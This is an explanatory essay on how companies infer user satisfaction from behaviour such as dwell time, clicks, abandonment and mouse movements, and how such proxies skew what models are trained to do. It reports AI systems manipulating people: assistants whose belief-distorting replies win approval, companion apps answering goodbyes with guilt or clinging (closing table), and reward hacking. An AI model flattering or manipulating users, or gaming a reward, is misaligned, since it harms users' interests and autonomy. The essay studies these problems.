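# Measuring user satisfaction from behaviour, and how such measures distort what a model is trained to do

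## What implicit signals are and what they stand in for

People who use search engines, video feeds, chatbots and coding assistants rarely say whether they were satisfied, so the companies that run these products infer it from what users did next, such as how long they stayed and whether they clicked, copied some text, asked again or left. An implicit signal is a record of such behaviour, used as evidence of what the user thought. Companies use these signals to compare versions of a product and to train the models inside it, so misreading behaviour can change what the product does.

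Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether rice she cooked three days ago is safe to eat, and closes the tab 40 seconds after the answer appears. There are at least four possible explanations. She may have read the answer and got what she needed. She may have given up on a long, hedged reply. The doorbell may have rung while she was reading. Or she may have found the answer plausible but not quite trusted it, and gone to check a food-safety website. In all four cases, the log records only when the answer appeared and when the tab closed. A rule of thumb from web search treats a stay of 30 seconds or more as a sign of satisfaction, so it would count all four as successes. A rule that treats leaving without another question as failure would misclassify the first case, where she left because she had what she needed. Search researchers call this good abandonment.

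Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer. The woman gave none, so the company uses the 40 seconds as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured directly. A thumbs-up is also a proxy if the company takes it to mean anything beyond the user liking the answer when they pressed the button.

### Four things a signal might stand for

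Satisfaction is the user's own judgement that an interaction met their need. Users can judge the same interaction differently at the time and later. Companies also often want implicit signals to stand for something other than the user's judgement.

Suppose a student asks an assistant to write an essay due in the morning and is delighted with the result. That delight is approval at the moment. Success at the task depends on whether the essay answers the set question and cites books that exist, which a teacher can check without asking the student. If, in exam week, the student wishes the assistant had explained the argument and left the writing to them, that is preference on reflection. Longer-term good depends on whether the student can write after two years of using the assistant this way. The student's opinion may be no help in judging that, because they may never look back, or may look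 back and see nothing wrong.

User approval is most likely to differ from task success when the user cannot check the work. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of developers at Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out that a developer may resent a correct answer they do not understand and welcome a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

There is some evidence from ratings that users sometimes approve of responses they would not endorse on reflection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of the assistant Claude had rated. They used a language model to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.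 But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted on the advice against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message the assistant drafted, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me". The rate was still above average among users who had taken on a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed.

The comparison is weaker than it seems because it uses different conversations and doesn't follow one person from approval to regret. The researchers also often identified bad outcomes by users' regret, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. Still, a company that trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged.

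Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that behavioural signals are biased towards fast, emotional reactions. They are frequent and similar across people, which makes them easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns from clicks and viewing time learns mostly from these reactions. The paper is about social media feeds and offers a framework but no new experiment. It is unclear how far the argument applies to someone debugging a spreadsheet with a chatbot.

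### Why companies watch instead of asking

The alternative to implicit signals is to ask users directly, but few of them answer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1 to 3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This figure is weakly sourced. It comes from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a "quick guide" on a company blog from May 2024.

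Counts from real logs are a better basis. Over nine weeks, the 372 developers sampled by Nam and colleagues rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns with Google's internal coding assistant. These ratings covered 0.6% of turns and appeared in 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. The 1 to 3% could be roughly right even if these counts are correct, because the percentages have different denominators. Someone who rates one answer a month counts fully towards a share of users but hardly at all towards a share of turns.

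Users rarely give ratings because doing so does almost nothing for them. Kelly and Teevan made this point about search engines in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* in 2003, and Nam and colleagues make it about developers, who have little reason to interrupt their work. Asking too often can also change what a company is trying to measure. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* that asking for ratings can alter how people search, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent requests for feedback lowered satisfaction.

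The users who do rate answers are also unrepresentative. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain that whether an answer gets a rating depends on how good it was, which is what the company wants to estimate. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, and 1% of satisfied users press a button, compared with 8% of dissatisfied users. The company collects 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, so its dashboard shows 33% approval even though 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

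Morandi and Viswanathan cite a real deployment with a gap of about that size, where the ratings implied 34% quality and the corrected estimate was 83%. The 83% is the output of a statistical model and comes from an earlier publication of the same correction method, so it is not an independent check. In a product where delighted users do most of the rating, the dashboard would instead overstate quality.

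Logs don't have either problem in the same form. The server that delivers an answer can record when it was delivered and what came next, for every user, with almost no extra work. In the same 40,000 sessions that held 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated queries and 4,773 rephrased ones, together more than 230 for every dislike. Some of these may not be complaints, but there are enough of them for statistical analysis.

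Volume matters a great deal in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the outcomes. In a hypothetical test with 10,000 sessions per version, the dislike rate in the Chinese logs would produce about 16 dislikes for each, and chance alone could easily produce 12 for one and 20 for the other. The same test would produce thousands of repeated queries per version, so a team that wants a quick answer will look at those.

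The practice is much older than chatbots and comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents people need. In 1994 Morita and Shinoda had eight people read and rate every article in their newsgroups for six weeks, and found that they spent longer on the articles they called interesting. In 2002 Joachims showed how to train a search ranking on clicks. A year later Kelly and Teevan surveyed thirty papers in the field and found that 18 dealt with people selecting or viewing whole items such as documents, which they attributed to how easy that behaviour is to record. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked searchers' eyes and called clicks "informative but biased", because clicks were hard to interpret as a judgement of a single page but reasonably accurate, on average, about which of two results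 a searcher preferred. Fox and colleagues found that behaviour in the browser was associated with the satisfaction people reported, and that for individual pages the best predictions combined clicks, time and how the person left. People seldom follow the links in a chatbot's answer, so chatbot developers turned to the conversation itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat or press thumbs-up, and used the predictions to choose training examples. In coding, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats each reply a developer types as an evaluation of the assistant's previous turn.

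### From the user to the model and back

Between the woman with the rice and the next version of the chatbot there is a chain of steps:

user's state → behaviour → log entry → label → reward → trained model → what the next user sees

Each arrow is an inference or a process that can go wrong in its own way.

The error between state and behaviour comes from ambiguity, because different states of mind can lead to the same act. Four states of mind led to one closed tab, and acts that seem more informative are also ambiguous. Hong and colleagues note that a user may share an answer because they admired it or because they wanted to complain about it.

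Logs can measure behaviour inaccurately. If someone stops reading a document after ten seconds to answer the door, the log may still show 40 seconds of reading. Kelly and Teevan warned that the time a document is on screen may differ from the time anyone spends examining it, although researchers routinely treated the two as equal.

Next, a rule or a classifier turns the log entry into a label such as "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". This label can be wrong, usually when the user did not react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a user who is happy with a response but does not copy it. If the company labels every uncopied answer as bad, that good answer becomes a negative example. Some kinds of answer also draw reactions more readily than others. People are far more likely to copy a block of code than a word of reassurance, even if both are equally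 welcome.

In the coding pipeline described in *The Verification Horizon*, the language model that labels each reply has to record separately whether the user was negative and whether the user was being fair. It also leans towards "neutral" when the evidence is unclear. These precautions lose some data but avoid some false labels.

Developers then have to turn the labels into a reward, the number that training is meant to maximize. They can't wait for a human reaction to every answer a model produces during training, so they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good a user would find each response. Its score serves as the reward. The prediction error can be large. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of paid volunteers as they compared pairs of answers. A reward model with access to those recordings picked the answer the person preferred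 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for reward models that read only the text and 50% for random guessing. Training on the better predictions still improved the language models in their tests, so a reward model can be useful even when it is wrong about a third of the time.

The error in the step from reward to trained model is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the satisfaction it stood for stalls or falls. Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For instance, if the label treats long visits as good, training may favour answers that take longer to read. In reward hacking, a blunter case, a model earns reward through a gap in how the developers compute it, without doing what they meant to encourage.

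The last arrow runs from the trained model to the next user, whose behaviour goes into the next log. Lerman draws this as a circle in which behaviour becomes data, data shapes the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what people see and so what they do. The error here is a feedback loop, because the company collects reactions only to the kind of answer its earlier labels favoured. If the new chatbot writes longer answers, people will take longer to read them, so they will seem more satisfied in the next month's log.

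## Measuring dwell time and deciding what it means

Dwell time is the time between a user's arrival at a page, video or answer and the next recorded action or departure. The measured time depends on which system records it. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a user who searches for "Garfield" and clicks a result. The visit could last 145 seconds according to the search engine's log but only 40 according to the browser's.

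### Two ways to time a visit

A search engine can log only what happens on its own pages. It records the click on a result, then nothing until the person comes back to click something else or type another query. The gap between those two events is server-side dwell time. It usually overstates the time spent on the page, because it includes anything else the person did before returning, such as answering email. If the person never returns, the final click has no dwell time, even though it may be the one that answered the question.

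Software in the browser, such as a toolbar, can record when a page opened and when the user closed it or moved on. This client-side dwell time leaves out the email, but it keeps running while the page sits in a background tab or the user is away. It also stops when the user follows a link, even if that link is what made the page useful. Kim and colleagues therefore added a third measure, trail dwell time, which is the total browser time on the clicked page and every page the user reached from it through links.

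They compared the three on clicks by Bing users who had agreed to share their toolbar data. Human assessors labelled each click as satisfied or dissatisfied without seeing any timings, and a classifier then predicted the label from dwell time. Half the clicks in the test were labelled satisfied, so guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Mean time, satisfied clicks | Mean time, dissatisfied clicks | Accuracy |
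|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 265 s | 179 s | 57% |
| Browser, clicked page only | 72 s | 68 s | 51% |
| Browser, whole trail | 287 s | 155 s | 60% |
| All three together | | | 67% |

The browser gives the better estimate of time on the page, but that estimate was almost useless as a predictor on its own. Kim and colleagues think server time did better because it also includes time on the pages people visited from the first one. None of the three measures predicts well alone. The test also excluded every click after which the user never returned to the search engine, since those clicks have no server time to compare.

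### Where the 30-second rule came from

In 2005 Fox and colleagues gave people a modified browser to use at work. It logged what they did after each search and immediately prompted them to rate the pages they had visited and the search session as a whole. The study therefore measured how well behaviour predicts the satisfaction users report at the time. It could not show whether a page was accurate, or what the reader thought of it a week later.

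That study's best predictions for single pages combined time with other signals, but later researchers often used only the 30-second limit. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) trace the limit to Fox's study and describe how others used such thresholds to re-rank search results and expand queries. They then test whether one limit suits every page.

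They sampled 7,500 queries from ten days of a search engine's logs. Assessors read each query, the queries before and after it, and the page the user had clicked, then estimated the user's satisfaction on a five-point scale. Two assessors judged each click, and a third settled disagreements. The top two points counted as satisfied, which covered 82.8% of clicks. The assessors were estimating someone else's satisfaction, so their labels are weaker evidence than the ratings Fox's searchers gave. The two 2014 papers report the same 82.8% and identical accuracy for server time, so they seem to share one set of labels and shouldn't count as independent tests.

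Two of the clicks show how the 30-second rule can be wrong. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, but the assessors judged the click dissatisfied. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm spent only 19 seconds on an easy page, and the assessors judged that click satisfied.

Raw dwell time also did poorly across the whole test set, giving the 57% in the table above when used alone. A classifier that used the topic of the query and page, the reading level and some properties of the query reached 73.7% without any timing data. Adding raw dwell time raised this to 74.2%, which was not a significant improvement.

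Kim and colleagues proposed estimating how long satisfied and dissatisfied people typically stay on pages of a given kind. This takes far more labelled clicks than assessors can supply, so they took another 104,000 from the logs and labelled a click dissatisfied if the user then reworded the query. They grouped these clicks by topic, type of query and reading level, so that one group might contain business queries that led to hard-to-read pages. In each group they fitted one gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times, to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks. They kept the 213 of 269 groups where the distributions fitted well enough.

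For a new click, a regression model estimates the two curves from the page's length, topic, readability and layout. The classifier can then use the ratio

p(observed time | satisfied, this kind of page) ÷ p(observed time | dissatisfied, this kind of page)

A ratio above 1 is evidence of satisfaction. Adding this and related features raised accuracy from 57% to 70% for the classifier that had used only dwell time, and from 74% to 81% for the strongest baseline. Some of the gain may come from the information about page length and layout that the new features add, rather than from a better interpretation of dwell time.

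In these curves, a click became more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied after about 160 seconds on easy pages, and only after more than 200 on hard pages. On pages of moderate difficulty, dissatisfied visits were most concentrated at around 30 seconds, which is where the old rule starts counting visits as successes. However, 160 seconds is not a suitable replacement for the 30-second threshold, because the crossing points come from data in which half the clicks were dissatisfied, and on the real search engine only about a sixth were.

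### What one long or short click is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the share of satisfied clicks matters. Take the assessors' 82.8% as the starting point, and suppose that 70% of satisfied clicks and 40% of dissatisfied clicks last at least 30 seconds. The 70% and 40% are invented. The probability that a long click is satisfied is then

(0.828 × 0.70) ÷ (0.828 × 0.70 + 0.172 × 0.40) = 0.580 ÷ 0.648 = 89%

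and for a short click it is

(0.828 × 0.30) ÷ (0.828 × 0.30 + 0.172 × 0.60) = 0.248 ÷ 0.352 = 71%

A long click raises the estimated chance that the user was satisfied from 83% to 89%, and a short click lowers it to 71%. A team that labels every short click a failure will therefore be wrong about seven times in ten. If it also labels every long click a success, it will be right on 68% of all clicks, which is worse than the 83% it would get by calling every click satisfied. In a test set balanced so that half the clicks were satisfied, the same invented rates would make only 33% of short clicks satisfied, and the rule would look sensible.

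Dwell time is more useful for comparing large groups of clicks. If the satisfied share fell by ten points, to 72.8%, the share of long clicks would drop from 64.8% to 61.8%, and a large A/B test could detect that. The comparison only works if the 70% and 40% rates stay the same in both versions. Suppose a redesign makes pages slower to read but no better, so that 75% of satisfied and 45% of dissatisfied clicks now pass 30 seconds. Long clicks would rise to 69.8%, and a team using the old rates would conclude that 99% of clicks were satisfied.

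People also differ in how long they stay when nothing is wrong. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (Homma, Seki and colleagues, 2020) covers about 12,000 users of Gunosy, a Japanese news app, over two weeks in April 2020. Of some 3.25 million article views, 28% lasted five seconds or less. The researchers grouped users by what they read. Typical dwell time was 8 seconds in the group that favoured pop idols and bikini models, 13 for cooking and lifestyle, 22 for entertainment and 27 for politics and the pandemic, so a 30-second rule would not count the typical reader in any of these groups as satisfied.

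Article length explained little of this, since its correlation with dwell time was 0.09. Someone who opens an article to see a photograph can finish in three seconds. When Homma and colleagues deleted the short views from people's histories, 31% of users moved to a different interest group, so a company that discards short views as noise loses information about what people like. The study had no satisfaction ratings, though, and some of the people who left quickly may well have been disappointed.

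### Long videos and long articles

The problem is easier to see with videos, because their length is known. Someone who watches for forty seconds may have finished a short video or seen only the opening of a long one. Platforms that rank videos by predicted watch time, as YouTube's engineers described doing in 2016, will tend to favour long ones even when viewers are no more interested in them.

In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) studied Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 320 million daily users. In a sample of over 20 billion views, watch time rose with video length. Over 11 months, the app also came to show more long videos and fewer short ones. Video length is a confounder because it affects both how long people watch and which videos the system shows them. Long videos then supply more of the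 training data, which can strengthen the system's preference for them.

The correction compares each view with views of videos of similar length. The researchers split the data into equal groups by duration and replaced each watch time with its percentile within the group. In an invented example, watching 12 seconds of a 15-second clip might exceed 60% of watch times for very short videos, while watching 40 seconds of a five-minute video might exceed only 30% of watch times for videos of similar length. The short video would then score higher despite its shorter watch time. A single model learns to predict these percentiles for videos of every length. Using more groups makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer views in each. About 30 groups gave the best results in offline tests.

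Zhan and colleagues convert the predicted percentile back into seconds before ranking the videos, which is a problem if the aim is satisfaction. In the invented example, that gives 12 seconds and 40 seconds again, so the long video still comes first. They did this because they wanted better forecasts of watch time and regard the extra minutes people spend on long videos as a real effect worth keeping. In a 24-hour live test on Kuaishou, the method raised total watch time by 0.746% over a baseline that predicted seconds directly, a large gain by the company's standards. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so the test gives no sign that viewers were happier. A team interested in satisfaction would do better to keep the percentile, and would still have to check it against something users said.

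The simpler method of dividing watch time by the video's length replaces the bias towards long videos with one towards short videos, because people finish short videos more often. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now handles this on YouTube Shorts. One part of the model predicts each reaction from the video's duration, the viewing session and how readily the user reacts in general, none of which measures the match between viewer and video. A separate part has to explain what is left over using three quantities, which represent how much the person watched, how actively they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative.

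In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised what the researchers call their primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%. They don't define the metric, and the model changed several things at once, so the gain can't be credited to the duration correction alone. Another result bears more directly on dwell time. Liked and disliked videos scored about the same on the quantity for watching, which makes sense because someone can watch a video to the end and then press dislike. The two sets differed clearly on the positive-or-negative quantity, which the model learned partly from survey answers and explicit negative feedback.

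Engineers at WeChat kept the click as the basic signal for articles and used dwell time to decide how much each click should count. In *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that a reader needs some minimum time to get anything from an article and that extra time matters less and less after that, so going from 1 second to 15 means much more than going from 601 to 615. They first discard clicks that don't qualify as a "valid read", which normally takes 15 seconds. To keep light users and short items in the training data, they also accept shorter visits of at least five seconds if the person clicked fewer than seven items in the past week or if the visit lasted longer than the shortest tenth of visits to the same article.

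Each remaining click gets a weight that depends on its dwell time T in seconds:

weight = 2.319 ÷ (1 + exp(−(T − 15) ÷ 20)) − 0.744

This gives a weight of 0.42 at 15 seconds, 0.83 at 30 and 1.35 at 60. The weight reaches 1.57 by 200 seconds and stays there however long the visit lasts. An abandoned tab left open for an hour therefore counts no more than a visit of a few minutes, which also deals with one of the measurement problems.

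The 15 and the 200 are one standard deviation either side of the average dwell time in WeChat's own traffic, on a logarithmic scale. Nobody checked them against readers' opinions. In a week-long A/B test on nearly 5 million users, the share of displayed articles that people clicked rose by 2.6%. Total dwell time fell, which Xie and colleagues had expected and accepted because they wanted people to get information efficiently and not to be "stuck in our system". Few companies would report that an improvement reduced time spent. But the evidence that readers were better off consists of more clicks and more short visits turning into longer ones.

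### Time spent on a chatbot's answer

Developers now also use dwell time to evaluate AI assistants. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on an image-based shopping assistant, includes average dwell time per session in its measures of success and describes it as "depth of attention". It pairs this with the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end, because dwell time can help distinguish careful reading from fast scrolling.

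Dwell time is even harder to measure for a chatbot's answer, because the answer usually appears word by word. If the clock starts when the user sends the question, an answer that takes 25 seconds to generate passes the 30-second test even if the user leaves in annoyance five seconds after it finishes. Starting the clock at the last word is no better, because many people read while the text is still arriving. Longer answers also increase both the wait and the reading time.

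The way an answer appears can change what people think of it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, used data from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. For repeated questions, the site chose at random between streaming a fresh answer and showing a stored one almost instantly. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version more superficial and more often incorrect. Among streamed answers, a longer wait had no detectable benefit in the votes, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Changing the server's speed can therefore change dwell time, votes and follow-up questions even if the model stays the same.

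The most direct evidence on reading behaviour comes from Chang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker picked topics they had heard of but didn't know well, and asked at least three questions about each. In about half the tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character of the text they were looking at.

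Tracking gaze and mouse movements provides much finer information than a single dwell time, including how long someone spent on each answer, how far they read and whether they went back. Using both raised accuracy in predicting people's choices from 55% to 64%. Mouse movements without gaze gave 63%, and gaze without the mouse gave 61%. This is encouraging for companies, because mouse movements are far easier to record than gaze, which requires a webcam. Time spent on each answer was among the most useful features, and people tended to read further into the answers they preferred.

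The researchers then used the predictions to tune eight small language models, with a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Another language model scored the results out of 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions from the mouse without gaze raised it by 0.35. The version with both signals raised it by only 0.19, although it had been the most accurate at predicting choices. The researchers suspect that it had fitted noise in the webcam data. The paper's abstract reports a nearly tripled improvement, which came from the version without gaze, alongside 64% accuracy, which came from the version with both signals. In a small check on 30 questions, human raters preferred the answers a model gave after tuning on both signals to its earlier ones, but they agreed with one another only weakly.

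Answer length affects these signals too. When the answer was short, the mouse often sat somewhere unrelated to what the person was reading. When it was long, people had to move the mouse over the text to scroll, so the mouse was usually near where they were looking. The mouse is therefore informative partly because some answers didn't fit in the box. The direct measures of length carried little weight in the prediction, but length could still affect it through the furthest point a reader reached, which can't exceed the length of the answer. This didn't push the tuned models towards longer answers, and those trained on mouse data wrote answers about a tenth shorter than before.

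The side-by-side design probably helped, because the same person read two answers to the same question in one sitting, and a slow reader was slow on both. A commercial chatbot usually shows one answer. When the workers saw a single answer and rated it from 1 to 5, the mouse, gaze and text features together explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings. Each worker's ratings rarely varied much within a session, which left little to predict. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so they could not glance at an answer and leave.

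## Interpreting closed tabs and ended sessions

When someone closes a tab or puts down their phone, the server usually receives no message, so the log ends with their last query. An engineer therefore has to choose a timeout, a period of inactivity after which the software treats the person as gone, and this choice affects how many departures the company counts.

Suppose 100 searches led to no click. The user searched again within five minutes after 40 of them, within half an hour after another 15, and within a day after another 20. After the other 25, the user did nothing for 24 hours. A five-minute timeout would count 60 of these searches as abandoned, a 30-minute timeout 45, and a 24-hour timeout 25. The short timeout wrongly counts people who were still thinking, while the long one misses someone who gave up on finding a plumber in the morning and looked up a football score that evening.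 The long timeout also records almost no abandoned searches from people who search all day, so the ones it does record come mostly from occasional users.

Published studies differ just as widely, so their percentages are not comparable. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) counted a query as abandoned only if the user made no click and no further query for 24 hours. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) counted any query without a click, even if the user tried another one moments later. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) treated a browsing session as over once the person had been out of the browser for five seconds.

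### Leaving because the need was met

Search companies generally took abandonment as a sign of failure. That made less sense once results pages began to show weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers, because a person could read the answer and leave without clicking.

Li and colleagues at Google tried to estimate how often this happened. They sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from a week of logs in autumn 2008. The United States and Japan each contributed 400 searches from phones and 400 from computers, and China contributed 1,000 of each. They had no way to ask the searchers, so they read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it without a click. "1 USD in GBP" passed, but "free ringtones" failed because the person presumably wanted the download. An ambiguous query passed if at least one strong interpretation did.

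| Abandoned searches that a results page could have answered | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures describe what an ideal page could do. The researchers judged that, on average, the pages Google actually returned clearly or possibly contained an answer for 70% of the answerable phone searches and 56% of the answerable computer searches.

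Li and colleagues call the percentages in the table upper bounds, but one of their footnotes shows that they could be too low. While watching a basketball game, one of the researchers searched for "iupui", the initials of a university that was playing, to learn what the letters stood for, and found the answer on the results page. The study's rules would treat this search as an attempt to reach the university's website, so it would not count as good abandonment. The difference between phones and computers is more convincing than any single percentage, since it appeared in all three countries. Some of it may reflect how slow and awkward it was to open a web page on a phone in 2008.

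Diriye and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked people why they abandoned searches, using both a survey about past searches and questions at the moment of abandonment, which don't rely on memory. Satisfaction was a common reason for leaving, but one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction. Interruptions are a likely cause of some of these. They are common enough that Lu, Harvey and Hoeber (2022), in *What's Interrupting Your Mobile Search?*, could study them by collecting diary entries from 20 people over ten days.

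A team that sorts every departure as "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" has no correct label for that fifth. This may not matter much in an A/B test, because interruptions should be about equally common in both versions. It matters more if the team uses each departure to label a particular answer as good or bad.

### Detecting good abandonment from gestures

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction in what people did on a phone screen before they left. They recruited 60 people, most of them young and with a computer science background, and gave them five small search tasks, such as finding a favourite celebrity's hair colour. Participants rated their satisfaction after each task, which produced 461 usable searches without a click, of which the researchers labelled 148 satisfied. The researchers added another 3,489 searches from a week of a digital assistant's logs in June 2015,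 and paid crowd workers to judge whether the user had been satisfied.

Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either dataset. People who spent longer viewing an answer box, relative to its size, were somewhat more likely to be satisfied, and people who swiped more were less likely to be. These correlations were weak, mostly around 0.1, but a classifier can combine many weak signals.

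| Method | Accuracy, user study | Accuracy, assistant logs |
|---|---|---|
| Call every search a failure | 68% | 55% |
| Call it a success unless the user reworded the query | 61% | 53% |
| Gestures only | 70% | 64% |
| Query and session details only | 73% | 64% |
| Gestures, query and session details | 75% | 68% |

The paper's headline result of 75% depends on query and session details as well as gestures. Gestures alone beat calling every search a failure by only two points in the user study, but by nine points on the logs.

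The way searches were labelled also made the session details more useful to the classifier. Participants rated whole tasks, so the researchers had to decide how to label each search. If a participant was satisfied with a task, they counted the last search as a success and all earlier ones as failures. A classifier that knows whether the user reworded a query can partly reproduce these labels without learning anything about satisfaction. The crowd workers judged each search from a screenshot and the queries before and after it, and the first two judges of a search agreed only 73% of the time.

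The table's second method is similar to a company assuming that silence means success. Among searches where the user neither clicked a result nor reworded the query, only 45% were successes in the user study and 49% in the logs, so in these two datasets, users who left quietly were about as likely to have failed as succeeded.

Williams and colleagues deliberately left out of their classifier most facts that the search engine controls, such as whether the page showed a weather box. Including them raised accuracy to 78% in the user study and 70% on the logs. But if a company used that classifier to evaluate its search engine, the engine's score could be improved by showing everyone a weather box.

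*Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) added a prediction of good abandonment, based on what was visible on the screen, to a measure of search success. In an A/B test with traffic from millions of users, this addition significantly affected how the measure performed. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2020) used mouse movements to study abandonment on computers, where there are no touch gestures.

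### What changes when the page contains an AI summary

Google now puts an AI-generated summary above the links on many results pages, which gives people more reason to leave without clicking. Pew Research Center studied the effect using browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 unique Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of the pages without one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one, and they clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of the pages that had one.

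The extra people who left could have found their answer or given up. Pew didn't ask them, so its data can't distinguish the two. It is also unclear how much of the difference the summaries caused, because some kinds of search produce them more often than others. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 60% of those that began with a question word such as "who" or "why".

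An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people end their session after 30% of questions and 14% of other searches, whether or not they see a summary. Suppose also that questions make up 75% of the searches with a summary and 12.5% of those without. Then

with a summary: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 14% = 26%

without a summary: 0.125 × 30% + 0.875 × 14% = 16%

This example produces Pew's two figures even though the summaries in it have no effect. The true effect is probably not zero, but measuring it would require showing or hiding the summary at random for the same kinds of search. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

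Google objected to the Pew study on the day it came out. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025), the company called the methodology flawed and the set of queries skewed, and said it had not observed significant drops in overall traffic to websites. The study's 900 panel members may not search the way everyone else does. But total traffic could hold steady while clicks per search fell, if people searched more. Google's statement included no figures on how often sessions end or whether people leave satisfied.

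Google has also argued that the remaining clicks are better. PPC Land quotes Google's John Mueller as saying in July 2025 that people who click from pages with AI summaries are more likely to spend more time on the site. Average dwell time could rise without any website or results page improving. If summaries answer the quick questions, the people who still click will be those with more to read.

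A team that launches such a feature can easily misread its numbers. In the invented example below, more people leave without clicking after the launch, but fewer of them leave dissatisfied.

| Per 100 search sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ended without a click | 20 | 35 |
| User was dissatisfied | 15 | 13 |
| User was satisfied | 5 | 22 |

If the team counts every departure without a click as a failure, failures seem to rise by 75%, and the team may withdraw a feature that helped. It would do little better by measuring the share of departures that were bad before the launch and assuming this stayed the same. That share was three-quarters, so the team would estimate 26 bad departures after the launch, twice the true number.

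A classifier as good as the best one in Williams and colleagues' user study would also get the direction wrong. That classifier recognised 74% of the bad abandonments and wrongly flagged 22% of the good ones. With those rates, it would flag

before: 0.74 × 15 + 0.22 × 5 = 12.2

after: 0.74 × 13 + 0.22 × 22 = 14.5

Bad departures would seem to increase because there are now many more good ones to misjudge. If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the count:

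bad departures = (flagged − 0.22 × all departures) ÷ (0.74 − 0.22)

This gives the correct figures, 15 before and 13 after. As with dwell time, though, the launch may change these rates, because someone reading a summary may swipe and pause differently from someone scanning a list of links. The team would have to measure the rates again by asking users.

### Replies that delay a departure

In the examples so far, the product has made it easier to leave, but companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend or partner, sometimes make it harder. In a preliminary study of three apps, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond.

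To see how the apps responded to a goodbye, the researchers had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then coded the app's reply for tactics such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, or describing the character physically holding the user back.

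| App | Goodbyes that met a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

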